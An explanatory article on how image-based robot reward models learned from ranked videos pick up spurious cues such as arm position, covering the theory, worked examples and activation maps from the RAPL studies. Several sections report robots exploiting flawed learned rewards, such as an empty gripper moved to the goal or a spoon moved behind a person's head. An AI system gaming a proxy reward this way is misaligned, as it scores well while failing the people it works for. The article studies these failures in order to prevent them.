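# Spurious Correlations in Robot Reward Models Learned from Images, and What Attention Maps Show About Them

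## How a robot learns a reward from ranked videos

A robot reward model is a neural network that scores camera images or videos of a robot at work. Engineers train the robot to act in ways that raise the score, so the score stands in for what a person wants done. One common way to build a reward model is to show people pairs of videos, ask which they prefer, and fit the network to their answers. A known weakness of this method is that the network can fit the answers by scoring something other than the task, such as the position of the robot's arm, if it varies with people's preferences in the training videos. A spurious correlation is a link like this one, which holds in the training data but is not part of what people care about.

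### Why the reward comes from people

These robots learn by reinforcement learning. The robot acts, receives a number (the reward) after each step, and adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward. Someone has to supply that reward. In a video game it can be the score on the screen, but household work has no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples: it is unclear how to write a reward for either task as a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

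Even when an engineer can write a reward by hand, they have to start again for the next task. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, give this as the main reason for replacing hand-made rewards with learned ones, since a general-purpose robot may attempt a great many tasks. A signal that only marks success at the end is easier to write, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, point out that it does not indicate whether the robot's current movement advances the task, does nothing, or undoes earlier progress. Some preferences also concern how the robot does a task more than the result. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, describe a robot that picks up a bag of chips by squeezing the middle, when the owner would rather it held the edge and left the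 chips whole.

A person could demonstrate the task instead, but that is hard when the robot's body is very unlike a human one. Ranking is easier because the person only has to recognise the better behaviour. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people watched two clips of one to two seconds each and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The researchers discarded the pairs that people could not compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. Each stored answer is a preference label, a record that one video ranked above another. In simulation, a program can replace the person and produce labels from a reward that the researchers chose.

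Labels for real robots take longer to collect. Tian and colleagues report that 200 rankings for a single task on a physical arm took about a day. So the reward models discussed here often have to learn from a few hundred labels or fewer, which is very little data for a network that takes in whole images.

### From rankings to scores

Rankings are usually easier to collect than numerical ratings of progress, but a robot cannot train on them directly, and something has to convert them into a score. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. Let $\hat r$ be the score that the network gives to one frame, and let $R(A)$ be the sum of those scores over all the frames of video $A$. The model sets the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ at

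$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

The second form depends only on the difference between the two sums. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

Suppose videos $A$ and $B$ have three frames each. The network scores the frames of $A$ at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which add up to 1.5, and those of $B$ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the person prefers $A$ is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, about 0.73. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's choice, which is about 0.31 if the person chose $A$ and about 1.31 if the person chose $B$. To lower the penalty, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, which raises the total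 score of the chosen video relative to the other. It repeats this over all the labelled pairs.

People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is a coin toss. This lowers the 0.73 above to 0.71 and caps any prediction at 0.95, however large the gap.

If the network added 10 to the score of every frame, both sums would rise by 30, and the difference, the probability and the penalty would not change. The labels therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward. This ambiguity is harmless, and shifting the scores to an average of zero removes it. The labels can also fail to determine which parts of the image the score depends on, which is a much more serious problem.

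### From an image to a score

The formula works with any function that turns a frame into a number. The experiments in *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) use a function built on ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015).

An image enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel. The first layer slides 64 small filters across the image. At each position, a filter computes a number that is large where the patch of image under it matches the filter's pattern. The numbers from one filter form a new grid, called a channel, and all the channels together form a feature map. The first layer's feature map has 64 channels, each 112 by 112. Each later layer applies filters to the previous layer's feature map in the same way. The grids become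 coarser and the channels more numerous, going from 56 by 56 with 64 channels to 28 by 28 with 128, 14 by 14 with 256, and finally 7 by 7 with 512.

A global average pooling layer then aggregates all the features, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes. Each of the 512 channels holds 49 values, and the layer replaces them with their average, leaving 512 numbers for the whole image. The idea comes from *Network In Network* (2013), which recommends it partly because averaging "sums out the spatial information", so the result changes little when something in the picture moves. That helps in naming the object in a photograph, but it makes pooling a less obvious choice for a robot whose task depends on where things are. The averages can still carry information about where something is, though only to the extent that the values in the channels change with position.

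A linear layer comes next. It turns the 512 averages into 32 numbers, each one a weighted sum of all 512. Write $F_i$ for the 512 channel values at grid position $i$ and $W$ for the table of weights. The 32 numbers are then

$$z = W^{\top}\left(\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} F_i\right).$$

This short list $z$ is the embedding of the image, and the part of the network that computes $z$ from the pixels is the encoder. The simplest design, a direct reward model, maps the image to a single score, which serves as $\hat r$ in the Bradley-Terry formula.

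Researchers rarely train such a network from scratch on a few hundred labels. They usually start with a pretrained network, whose weights were learned on another task. Here the task was classifying photographs from ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images sorted into 1,000 classes. Tian and colleagues replaced the layer that named the class with the 32-number layer. They took this setup from *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021), a study of robots that learn from videos of differently shaped agents.

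Frozen weights are weights that training does not change. These experiments freeze weights in two stages. While the preference labels come in, only the last linear layer changes, and the earlier layers keep their weights from ImageNet training. Once the robot starts to learn, the whole reward model is frozen so that the robot pursues a fixed target. Because the earlier layers are frozen in the first stage, the labels cannot change the 512 averages, only the weights that the last layer puts on them. If those averages carry information about the arm, the table and the objects all at once, several mixtures of that information may fit the labels about equally well.

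### Two objects and an arm

Tian and colleagues set a simulated Franka, a common make of robot arm, in front of a table with two objects and a marked goal region. The person wants the arm to push both objects to the region together. Pushing them one at a time would also clear the table, but the person dislikes it. In words, the true reward at any moment is the distance from the goal to whichever object is farther away, plus the distance between the two objects, all with a minus sign:

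$$r^* = -\max(d_1, d_2) - \lVert p_1 - p_2 \rVert.$$

Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances of the two objects from the goal, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their positions. The best possible value is zero.

Suppose the objects lie in line with the goal, 0.4 and 0.5 metres from it and 0.1 metres apart. The reward is $-0.5 - 0.1 = -0.6$. If the arm pushes the nearer object to the goal and leaves the other, the farther object is still 0.5 metres away and the gap between them grows to 0.5 metres, so the reward falls to $-1.0$. If the arm instead moves the pair forward by 0.4 metres, the reward rises to $-0.2$. A robot trained on this formula therefore gets more reward at every step for keeping the objects together.

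The simulator describes the scene with 18 numbers: ten for the joints of the arm, six for the positions of the objects in three dimensions, and two for their distances from the goal. The formula for the true reward uses only the last eight, so the reward does not depend on the arm or on anything in the background, such as the colour of the table.

The person was simulated too, by a program that drew videos at random in groups of three and ranked the videos in each group by $r^*$. The training set was 150 of these triplets. The researchers chose the pool of videos so that good, middling and bad behaviour were about equally common. They trained a direct reward model on the triplets, and also their own alternative, RAPL. RAPL uses the same labels to train the embedding, then computes the reward by matching the robot's video to a preferred one.

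The policy received the 18 numbers that describe the true state of the scene, and no images. The camera images therefore affected the robot only through the reward. If the robot failed under one reward model and succeeded under another, with the rest of the training the same, the reward caused the difference. Simulation also makes it possible to compare the learned reward with $r^*$, which can't be done with a real person because nobody has the formula for that person's $r^*$.

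### Spurious features and distribution shift

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022; a different group from Tian's) divides a reward model's inputs into causal features, which influence the true reward, and nuisance features, which do not. Nuisance features can still correlate with causal ones in the data, because they share a cause or because of how the videos were collected. A spurious feature is a nuisance feature that correlates with causal features in this way, so it predicts the training labels without influencing the true reward.

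In the grouping task, the gripper's position could be a spurious cue. When the arm pushes both objects to the goal, the gripper also ends up near the goal, and in many poor videos it stops somewhere else. A network that scored a frame by how close the gripper is to the goal would get many of the rankings right. It would go wrong on videos in which the arm delivers one object and abandons the other, so a network trained on a mixed set of videos would more plausibly base its score partly on the objects and partly on the arm. Such a score may fit 150 triplets very well.

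Problems arise when a robot trains on the score. It can move its empty gripper straight to the goal and collect the part of the score that comes from the arm, while the objects stay where they were and the true reward stays at $-0.6$. If the training videos contained few frames of an empty gripper at the goal, few labels would have lowered that score. This is distribution shift, in which the reward model has to score images that differ in kind from those it learned from. A change of camera or robot can also cause it, but here the cause is the robot's own learning, because training for a high score moves the robot towards places where the score is wrongly high.

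Tien and colleagues observed this in a simulated feeding task. Nearly all the training examples brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, and the learned reward tracked the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth when it should have tracked the true distance. The two agree in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps improving as the spoon moves behind the head, and the robot moved the spoon there. New labels can catch such errors as they develop. Christiano and colleagues kept asking for comparisons of the robot's latest behaviour and found that this stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. In the grouping task, all the labels were collected before the robot began to learn, so no later label could correct the score.

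The arm is a possible source of spurious correlation because it moves the objects, so its position in the image changes with theirs. The background is another because it can fill much of the frame and so weigh heavily in every pooled average. With only 150 triplets, small differences in the background between videos may also correlate with the rankings by chance.

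## Theory: why rankings do not settle which parts of the image matter

In the training videos, the objects usually make good progress when the arm pushing them follows a good path. The training loss is low whenever the model scores the preferred video well above the other, regardless of which part of the image it uses. The labels therefore may not determine whether the model relies on the arm or the objects, in which case the outcome depends on something else about the training.

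*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) reduces the problem to two strongly correlated features, only one of which affects the true reward. A method that only minimises the penalty can learn a reward that depends on the wrong feature. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants a robot arm to pick up a box big enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a model can make no training errors by scoring boxes on their colour, and later favour a small red box over a large blue one.

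The argument depends on how closely the arm and the objects move together in the videos, and choosing the videos carefully can weaken this correlation. Tian and colleagues used an even mix of good and bad videos, but that doesn't weaken it by itself, because the arm can move with the objects in both kinds. They say the design of this set needs more study.

### What unlimited comparisons would settle

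*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) addresses how much of the problem more labels would solve, in the extreme case of infinite data. It treats a source of data as a function $f$ that takes a reward and returns the data that reward would produce. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of that data can distinguish the two rewards. This ambiguity does no harm if both rewards lead to the same best policy.

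For comparisons of whole videos, with a person whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they proved that the data fix the reward up to two kinds of change. One is any change to the reward for steps that the robot can never reach. The other is potential shaping, which assigns a credit $\Phi(s)$ to each state $s$ and changes the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

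Here $a$ is the action, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each step adds a credit that the next step subtracts. Over an endless run, only the starting state's credit remains, with a minus sign. If every run starts with the same credit, all the totals shift by the same amount, so no comparison between runs changes.

Potential shaping shows that a reward can depend on the arm and still be harmless. For example, a shaping term can compare consecutive frames using a potential that rises as the gripper nears the goal. The robot then gains reward for moving an empty gripper there but loses it over the rest of the run, so the best policy stays the same. A network that scores one frame at a time has no access to the previous frame, so an arm term in its score will not usually cancel in this way.

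The theorem is more favorable to reward learning than the opening argument suggests. A robot can reach a state with an empty gripper at the goal and the objects left behind, so unlimited comparisons would include that state and show that the person gives no credit for it. The ambiguity in the grouping task therefore comes from missing videos, not from a limit on what comparisons can reveal. Skalse and colleagues state that their results describe infinite data and that real data sets may be quite small. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term "feasible set" for the rewards that remain equally plausible given the feedback. A small data set can leave a much larger feasible set than the theorem describes, so guarantees for finite data tend to include coverage conditions, which require enough variety in the data. *On Generalizing Preference-based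 Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) has conditions that serve this purpose in its guarantees.

The theorem also assumes that people make errors in a particular way. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if a person picks the better video 73% of the time, the gap between the two scores is 1. If the person never errs, their choices show only which video is better. Skalse and colleagues show that such error-free comparisons never determine the scale of the reward, and in some environments leave much more undetermined. They note that these comparisons are an exception to their finding that most kinds of data are enough to compute a best policy in the same environment. A simulated person who always ranks by $r^*$ produces these less informative labels.

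A person's choices may not follow the formula at all. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies people who attend more closely to some comparisons than to others and otherwise fall back on default choices. ("Attention" here means the person's, not the network's.) The paper proves that for any candidate reward and any degrees of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly. Even without defaults, any reward that orders every compared pair as the data do can fit the exact choice frequencies, because the assumed attention can vary from pair to pair. A larger network or more labels of the same kind cannot show which of these rewards is correct. The arm-based score fits too if it orders all the compared pairs correctly.

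Labels that determine which parts of the image matter in one environment may not do so in another. A set of Franka videos contains no frames of a different robot, so comparisons of those videos don't directly constrain the score of such a frame. Skalse and colleagues note that when two environments have very different reachable states, nothing can be guaranteed, and the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, meaning the kinds of function it tends to pick when the data allow several.

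### How much 150 labels can determine

Hwang and colleagues point out that a choice between two videos carries at most one bit of information. A set of 150 such choices therefore carries at most 150 bits, while the linear layer that turns 512 averages into 32 numbers has $512 \times 32 = 16{,}384$ weights. Tian and colleagues used rankings of three videos. Three videos have six possible orders, so a full ranking carries up to $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits, and 150 rankings carry up to about 388 bits.

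The gap is large, but weights and labels are different units, and networks with far more weights than labels often work well. The number of weights also overstates how flexible the scoring is. If the score is a weighted sum of the 32 numbers, and each of those is a weighted sum of the 512 averages, then the score is equivalent to a single weighted sum of the averages, with 512 weights.

In that simpler form, the predicted probability for a pair of videos depends only on a weighted sum of 512 differences. Each difference is one of the 512 averages, added up over all the frames of one video, minus the same total for the other video. Each pair gives one list of differences, so with 150 pairs the 512 weights can change in at least $512 - 150 = 362$ independent directions without affecting any prediction on the training pairs. A triplet gives two independent lists, so 150 triplets leave at least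 $512 - 300 = 212$ such directions.

A free direction is a problem only if the robot later produces images that differ along it, as an image of an empty gripper at the goal might. At 300 triplets there are 600 lists, more than 512, so the count no longer guarantees a free direction. Some directions may still be almost free, because when two features nearly always rise and fall together, the data barely constrain how the weight is divided between them.

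Most labels also don't help distinguish a score based on the arm from one based on the objects. A label helps only if the two scores would rank that pair differently. Suppose they disagree on five pairs out of 150. A score that uses the arm alone then gets 145 right, or 97%, and would do about as well on held-out videos from the same pool. Adding thousands of labels on pairs where the scores agree would not reveal that it ignores the objects. Tien and colleagues trained the reward for their feeding robot on 52,326 comparisons, and it ranked 97.6% of held-out pairs correctly, but it led the robot to move the spoon behind the person's head.

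### A worked example with two features

Let $o$ measure how far a video moves the objects towards the goal, from 0 to 1, and let $a$ measure how far it moves the arm along the usual path, from 0 to 3. In every training video $a = 3o$, so the arm feature varies three times as much as the object feature. The person cares only about $o$. The network scores a video by

$$R = w_a a + w_o o,$$

and training starts with both weights at zero.

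Take a pair in which the preferred video is ahead by $\Delta$ on the objects, and therefore by $3\Delta$ on the arm. If the model gives probability $p$ to the person's choice, one step of gradient descent (the standard training method, which moves the weights in the direction that lowers the penalty fastest) makes the changes

$$w_a \leftarrow w_a + \eta(1-p)\,3\Delta, \qquad w_o \leftarrow w_o + \eta(1-p)\,\Delta,$$

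where $\eta$ is the step size. Every step adds three times as much to the arm's weight as to the objects' weight, so the weights stay at 3 to 1 throughout. When the arm and the objects both complete their movement, the arm contributes $3 \times 3 = 9$ parts of the score and the objects contribute $1 \times 1 = 1$ part. The arm supplies 90% of a score that should not depend on it at all.

To make the numbers easier to read, scale the weights so that this complete video scores 1. Many pairs of weights do so, and all of them give identical scores on every training video. They disagree about videos in which the arm and the objects come apart:

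| Arm weight | Object weight | Both move correctly | Only the arm does | Only the objects do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.33 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |

The top row is the true reward, and the third row is the one gradient descent finds. Under the third row's reward, a robot that waves an empty gripper along the right path earns 0.9. A video in which the objects reach the goal without the usual arm movement, perhaps because a different robot pushed them, earns 0.1. The reward in the bottom row subtracts points for moving the objects, and this could not be detected from the training labels.

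Rewards based on the arm and on the object fit the labels equally well, and the relative size of the two features determines how gradient descent divides the score between them. If the arm feature varies $k$ times as much as the object feature, the arm's share of the score is $k^2/(k^2+1)$, which is 80% for $k = 2$ and 50% for $k = 1$. Rescaling the features to vary equally would therefore at most halve the arm's share. Weight decay, a common extra penalty on large weights, wouldn't help either. For $k = 3$, the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give the complete video a score of 1 are 0.3 on the arm and 0.1 on the object. Their sum of squares is 0.1, compared with 1 for the true reward.

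In a real network the features are mixtures of channel averages, and the factor of three is only an illustration. Still, when an arm that fills much of the frame moves, it can change many more positions of the 7 by 7 grid than a small object can, so it plausibly has a larger effect on the averages.

Adding comparisons between a video in which only the arm moves and one in which nothing moves breaks the correlation. The person says the two are equally good, and training counts this as half a vote for each, so the penalty is lowest when the two scores are equal, which requires $3w_a = 0$. If the person also prefers the complete video to the motionless one 73% of the time, the weights must also satisfy $3w_a + w_o = 1$. The only weights that meet both conditions are zero for the arm and 1 for the objects.

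Very few such videos are enough in principle, but the correction is slow. If they make up 3 of 150 comparisons, the slope of the penalty near the solution implies that plain gradient descent removes the arm's weight roughly 450 times more slowly than it learns to score the complete video, or about 100 times more slowly if they make up 15 of 150. Halfway through the correction, the weights are about 0.15 and 0.55 and the empty gripper still scores 0.45, so an engineer who stops when the training accuracy looks good may stop too early. Having only three labels also leaves little protection against a mistaken answer.

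### Shortcuts and simple rules

In a full image network, the outcome depends on more than the size of the features. "Shortcut learning" is when a network picks up a rule that works on its training data, and on test data of the same kind, but fails once conditions change. Chen and colleagues give the example of CoinRun, a video game where the coin is always to the right. An agent trained on the game can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. The game's reward is correct in this case, and the shortcut is in the agent's behaviour. A learned reward can itself contain a shortcut, and then even an agent that learns perfectly will follow it.

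Simplicity bias is one explanation for shortcuts. When a simple rule and a complicated one both fit the data, networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn the simple one. The true reward in the grouping task combines several distances between small objects and the goal, while a rough rule based on the arm needs only the position of one large shape.

The frozen layers may make this worse. The last layer computes only weighted sums, and a weighted sum cannot compute the larger of two distances unless the frozen channels already respond to something similar. If no weighted sum of these channels tracks the objects well, using the arm improves the fit, unlike in the worked example, where the arm was only one of several equally good options. Comparisons that break the correlation would then make the arm less useful, but they could not provide the missing information about the objects.

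Recent experiments are consistent with this account, although most of them introduce the misleading cue deliberately. Hwang and colleagues trained reward models to favour picking up the larger of two cubes, which was always red, and then swapped the colours. A standard model's accuracy fell from 98% to 54% when its input was a list of numbers describing the scene, and from 83% to 17% when it was images. Guessing would score 50%, so the image model was mostly following colour. The two versions used different encoders, so their results don't isolate the effect of images. In the version without images, raising the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 improved the standard methods only marginally, as one would expect when the new comparisons mostly repeat the same correlation.

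Chen and colleagues found that chance also affects which goal the reward model learns. They repeated each run with five random seeds, and good methods differed from bad ones mainly in how many of the five runs ended with a reward for the misleading goal. If the labels had determined the goal, the seed would have made much less difference.

### When the arm is part of the task

So far the arm has counted as irrelevant, which is true by definition in the grouping task but less clear in others. The owner of the bag of chips cares where the gripper closes, and someone handing over a full cup may care whether the robot holds it by the handle or the rim. A reward model that ignored the gripper would miss these preferences.

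The answer can even change between the description of a task and its formula. In another simulated task from Tian and colleagues, the robot pushes an object to a goal past an off-limits zone. In words, the person wants both the robot and the object to stay out of the zone. The formula is

$$r^* = -d_{\text{goal}} - 2 \cdot \mathbb{1}[d_{\text{zone}} < d_{\text{safe}}],$$

where $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the object's distance from the goal, $d_{\text{zone}}$ is its distance from the zone, and the bracket equals 1 when the object comes closer than the safe distance and 0 otherwise. The robot's own position does not appear. If the robot cuts through the zone while the object stays clear, the formula subtracts nothing, though the person in the description would object. A reward model that lowered its score for this would be relying on a spurious feature according to the formula and respecting the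 person's wishes according to the description.

"The arm" is also too coarse a category. Tien and colleagues use a task called Reacher, in which a simulated arm must bring its tip to a target. The true reward depends on the distance from tip to target and on the size of the arm's actions. The tip's position is therefore part of the task and the joint angles and speeds are not, but an image of the arm shows the tip and joints together. Tien and colleagues add that a feature can influence the true reward in one context and not in another.

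An arm movement can also be a necessary step that the true reward does not count. In a harder version of the grouping task, with extra objects on the table, the robot has to grasp one rectangular block and use it to push a second, because the bare gripper cannot push the second block steadily. When the gripper has just closed on the correct block, the robot has made progress, but no object has moved and $r^*$ is unchanged. Some reward for this grasp could help the robot learn, but it does harm if the robot can keep collecting it without pushing anything.

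No formula gives a real person's true reward, so whether the arm is spurious depends on what that person wants. One way to find out is to show them pairs of videos in which the objects move identically but the arm moves differently. If they have no preference within these pairs, any dependence of the score on the arm's movement is spurious for that person and task. If they consistently prefer some arm movements to others, the arm is part of the true reward.

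## The activation maps that showed attention to the robot arm

In a simpler two-dimensional version of the grouping task, the direct reward model had been competitive with RAPL. But when Tian and colleagues tested both models with a simulated Franka arm, they were surprised that robots trained on the direct model mostly failed, even though it had learned from the same 150 rankings as RAPL with a similar training objective. To look for the cause, they drew heat maps over camera images to show which areas contributed most to each network's embedding. The direct model's maps were bright over the robot arm and the background, which the researchers described as irrelevant areas that can give rise to spurious correlations.

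The maps first appeared in *What Matters to You?*, a paper at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations. Tian and colleagues printed them again in December 2024 in an extended version, which adds experiments on a physical arm. The captions are nearly identical, so the reprinted maps are probably not from a second test. The extension doesn't seem to have a journal version, since the CMU Intent Lab, co-author Andrea Bajcsy's group, lists it as a preprint on a page that also includes papers from 2026.

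### Rankings as judgments of similarity

A direct model has to learn from the rankings both which features of the image matter and how to turn them into a score. RAPL uses the rankings only to learn which features matter. The method assumes that people see a scene through an internal representation that keeps what matters to them. Nobody can observe that representation, so Tian and colleagues train the embedding to reproduce the similarity judgments that people's internal representation would lead to.

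Suppose a person ranks video $A$ best, $B$ second and $C$ last. RAPL treats this as a judgment that $B$ is more similar to $A$ than $C$ is, in the respects the person cares about. If $d(A,B)$ is the distance between two videos after the encoder has turned their frames into embeddings, the model sets the probability of this judgment at

$$P = \frac{e^{-d(A,B)}}{e^{-d(A,B)} + e^{-d(A,C)}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with negative distance in place of the direct model's total score. If $B$ is 0.2 from $A$ and $C$ is 1.2 from $A$, the probability is about 0.73. Training adjusts the last layer's weights to raise this probability across all triplets, which tends to move second-ranked videos closer to the best ones and the worst ones farther away.

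This formula does not steer the embedding away from the arm. In the earlier example, the arm feature is always three times the object feature. Suppose that $A$, $B$ and $C$ move the objects 1, 0.6 and 0.1 of the way to the goal. If the embedding is the object feature and the distance is the absolute difference, $B$ is 0.4 from $A$ and $C$ is 0.9. If the embedding is the arm feature, the distances are 1.2 and 2.7. Both embeddings order the videos correctly, but the arm embedding gives the person's ranking a higher probability, 0.82 compared with 0.62. RAPL could therefore learn the same shortcut as the direct model, and only an experiment can show whether it did.

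### Matching one video to another

A video is a sequence of embeddings, one for each frame, so RAPL needs a way to measure the distance between two sequences. It uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. Imagine a kilogram of sand split equally among the frames of the first video. The sand has to end up split equally among the frames of the second, and moving it between two frames costs more when their embeddings differ more. The distance is the lowest possible total cost,

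$$d = \min_{\mu} \sum_{t}\sum_{t'} c(z_t, z'_{t'})\,\mu_{t,t'},$$

where $z_t$ and $z'_{t'}$ are the embeddings of frame $t$ of the first video and frame $t'$ of the second, $c$ is the cost of moving a kilogram between them, and $\mu_{t,t'}$ is the amount moved. The table of all these amounts is the transport plan. The papers give cosine distance as an example of $c$. It is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

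Take two videos of two frames each, so that every frame holds half a kilogram. Matching first frame to first frame costs 0.1 per kilogram, and second to second costs 0.2. The crossed matches cost 0.9 and 0.8. The straight plan costs $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.15$ and the crossed plan costs 0.85, so the distance is 0.15. (The extension prints the distance with a minus sign in front. That would make badly matched videos count as close, so it looks like a misprint.)

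An exact solution takes too long to compute for large problems, so Tian and colleagues solve an approximate version. This version adds a term that favours spreading each frame's sand over several frames, which lets a fast procedure called the Sinkhorn algorithm find the plan.

The same plan provides the reward. When the robot trains, RAPL compares the video of its latest run with a video of preferred behaviour, and frame $t$ of the run receives

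$$r_t = -\sum_{t'} c(z_t, z^{+}_{t'})\,\mu^{*}_{t,t'},$$

where $z^{+}_{t'}$ are the embeddings of the preferred video and $\mu^*$ is the cheapest plan. In the example, the first frame earns $-0.05$ and the second $-0.10$. The researchers supplied ten expert videos, and for each run the method picks the closest one. The robot therefore earns more when its frames have embeddings close to those of a good run. If the embedding still contains the position of the arm, part of the reward will be for copying the expert's arm movements.

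Tian and colleagues also plotted some of the transport plans as grids, with the expert video along one axis and a second video along the other. When the second video showed preferred behaviour, RAPL's plan had its largest values along the diagonal, so each frame matched the frame at the same point in the expert video. When it showed disliked behaviour, the values were nearly uniform. Two other encoders, trained without preference labels, gave blurred plans in both cases. RAPL's embedding separated good videos from bad ones in these examples, but an embedding of the arm's path could produce the same pattern if the arm moved differently in the disliked video.

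The labels train different things in the two methods, and the direct model also scores each frame without expert videos to compare it with. To separate the effect of the embedding from that of the matching, the researchers ran the same matching with several encoders that had not learned from the rankings. Robots trained on those rewards also mostly failed.

### The three networks in the comparison

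The map study compares three networks: RAPL with 150 rankings, the direct model with the same 150, and the direct model with 300. All three learned from the simulated person's rankings of Franka videos. They also share the frozen ResNet-18 layers described earlier, so the 7 by 7 grids in the final feature map are identical for the same frame. Any difference between their activation maps of that frame must come from the weights of the last layer.

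The researchers drew the maps on images of the Franka and a Kuka, a different make of arm that did not appear in the ranked videos. The captions label the networks by the number of "demos", but these numbers refer to rankings.

Tian and colleagues describe the direct model as mapping an image to a single score, but they do not explain how it gets from its "final embedding" to that score. A map of the embedding leaves out this last step. They also trained RAPL on 100, 50 and 25 rankings but did not show maps for those versions. Those maps might have shown whether the brightness on the arm fades with more rankings.

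### How they built the maps

The 32 numbers of the embedding have no location in the image, because pooling comes before the last layer. In an appendix to the conference paper, Tian and colleagues get around this by reversing the order of these two operations. Pooling the channel values $F_i$ and applying the last layer's weights $W$ are both weighted sums, so their order doesn't affect the result:

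$$z = W^{\top}\left(\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} F_i\right) = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} G_i, \qquad G_i = W^{\top} F_i.$$

The network now computes 32 numbers at every grid position and averages them afterwards. The embedding is unchanged, but the intermediate result $G$ is a 7 by 7 grid with 32 channels, so it still has a spatial layout.

The researchers turn the last layer into a 1-by-1 convolution, in which each filter covers a single grid position instead of a patch and returns a weighted sum of the 512 values there. The 32 columns of $W$ become the 32 filters, with no retraining or new weights. They call this step "kernel inflation" and credit it to work by Xu and colleagues that reused image networks for three-dimensional point clouds. (Chenfeng Xu is also an author of both RAPL papers.) The researchers describe the whole procedure as applying a linear probe, although it doesn't train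 a new model to predict anything.

Finally they average the 32 channels at each position:

$$m_i = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{k=1}^{32} G_{i,k}.$$

The 49 values $m_i$ form the activation map. The papers call it an attention map, although a ResNet, unlike a transformer, does not compute explicit attention weights for the parts of its input.

Suppose, for example, that the grid has only two positions, one on the arm and one on an object, and the feature map has two channels. The last layer has two outputs. The first adds the two channels, and the second subtracts channel 2 from channel 1.

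| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Map value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Object | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

The usual order averages each channel first, giving 2.5 and 1.5, and the last layer then outputs 4 and 1. The reversed order computes the outputs at each position and then averages them, which also gives 4 and 1. The arm looks brighter on the map because its value is 4 and the object's is 1. Part of this difference arises because the object's two outputs have opposite signs and partly cancel in the last column.

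To lay the map over the camera image, the researchers enlarged it from 7 by 7 to 224 by 224 pixels, so each value covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. In the figure, bright yellow marks the areas that contribute most to the embedding, according to the caption, and dark purple marks those that contribute less.

Tian and colleagues do not describe how they assigned the colours, so readers can't tell whether brightness is comparable between maps. *World-to-Wrist* (2026), a paper on robot policies, rescales each of its attention maps separately, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and warns readers not to compare brightness between images. If Tian and colleagues did the same, a map with values of 4 on the arm and 1 on the object would look identical to one with values of 1.1 and 1.0. Every map would have a bright yellow area somewhere, even if its values were nearly equal.

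### What the researchers saw

On the Franka images, Tian and colleagues found that the direct model trained on 150 rankings attended to irrelevant areas such as the robot arm and the background. With 300 rankings, its attention shifted slightly towards the objects but was still high on the robot. RAPL, with 150 rankings, focused on the objects, the goal region and the area where the robot touches the objects, and less on the arm.

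They gave much the same account of RAPL on the Kuka images, where the arm looked different from any in the ranked videos. Of the direct model, they said only that it paid more attention to the arm than RAPL did on these images, and they did not discuss the 150- and 300-ranking versions separately. If the reading is right, RAPL's focus on the objects did not depend on how one particular robot looked.

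The conference paper's opening figure compares the encoder before and after RAPL training. In the caption, Tian and colleagues write that attention starts on the end-effector (the tool at the end of the arm, here the gripper) and moves to the objects and the goal region. The arm was therefore already bright in the map before the encoder had learned from any rankings.

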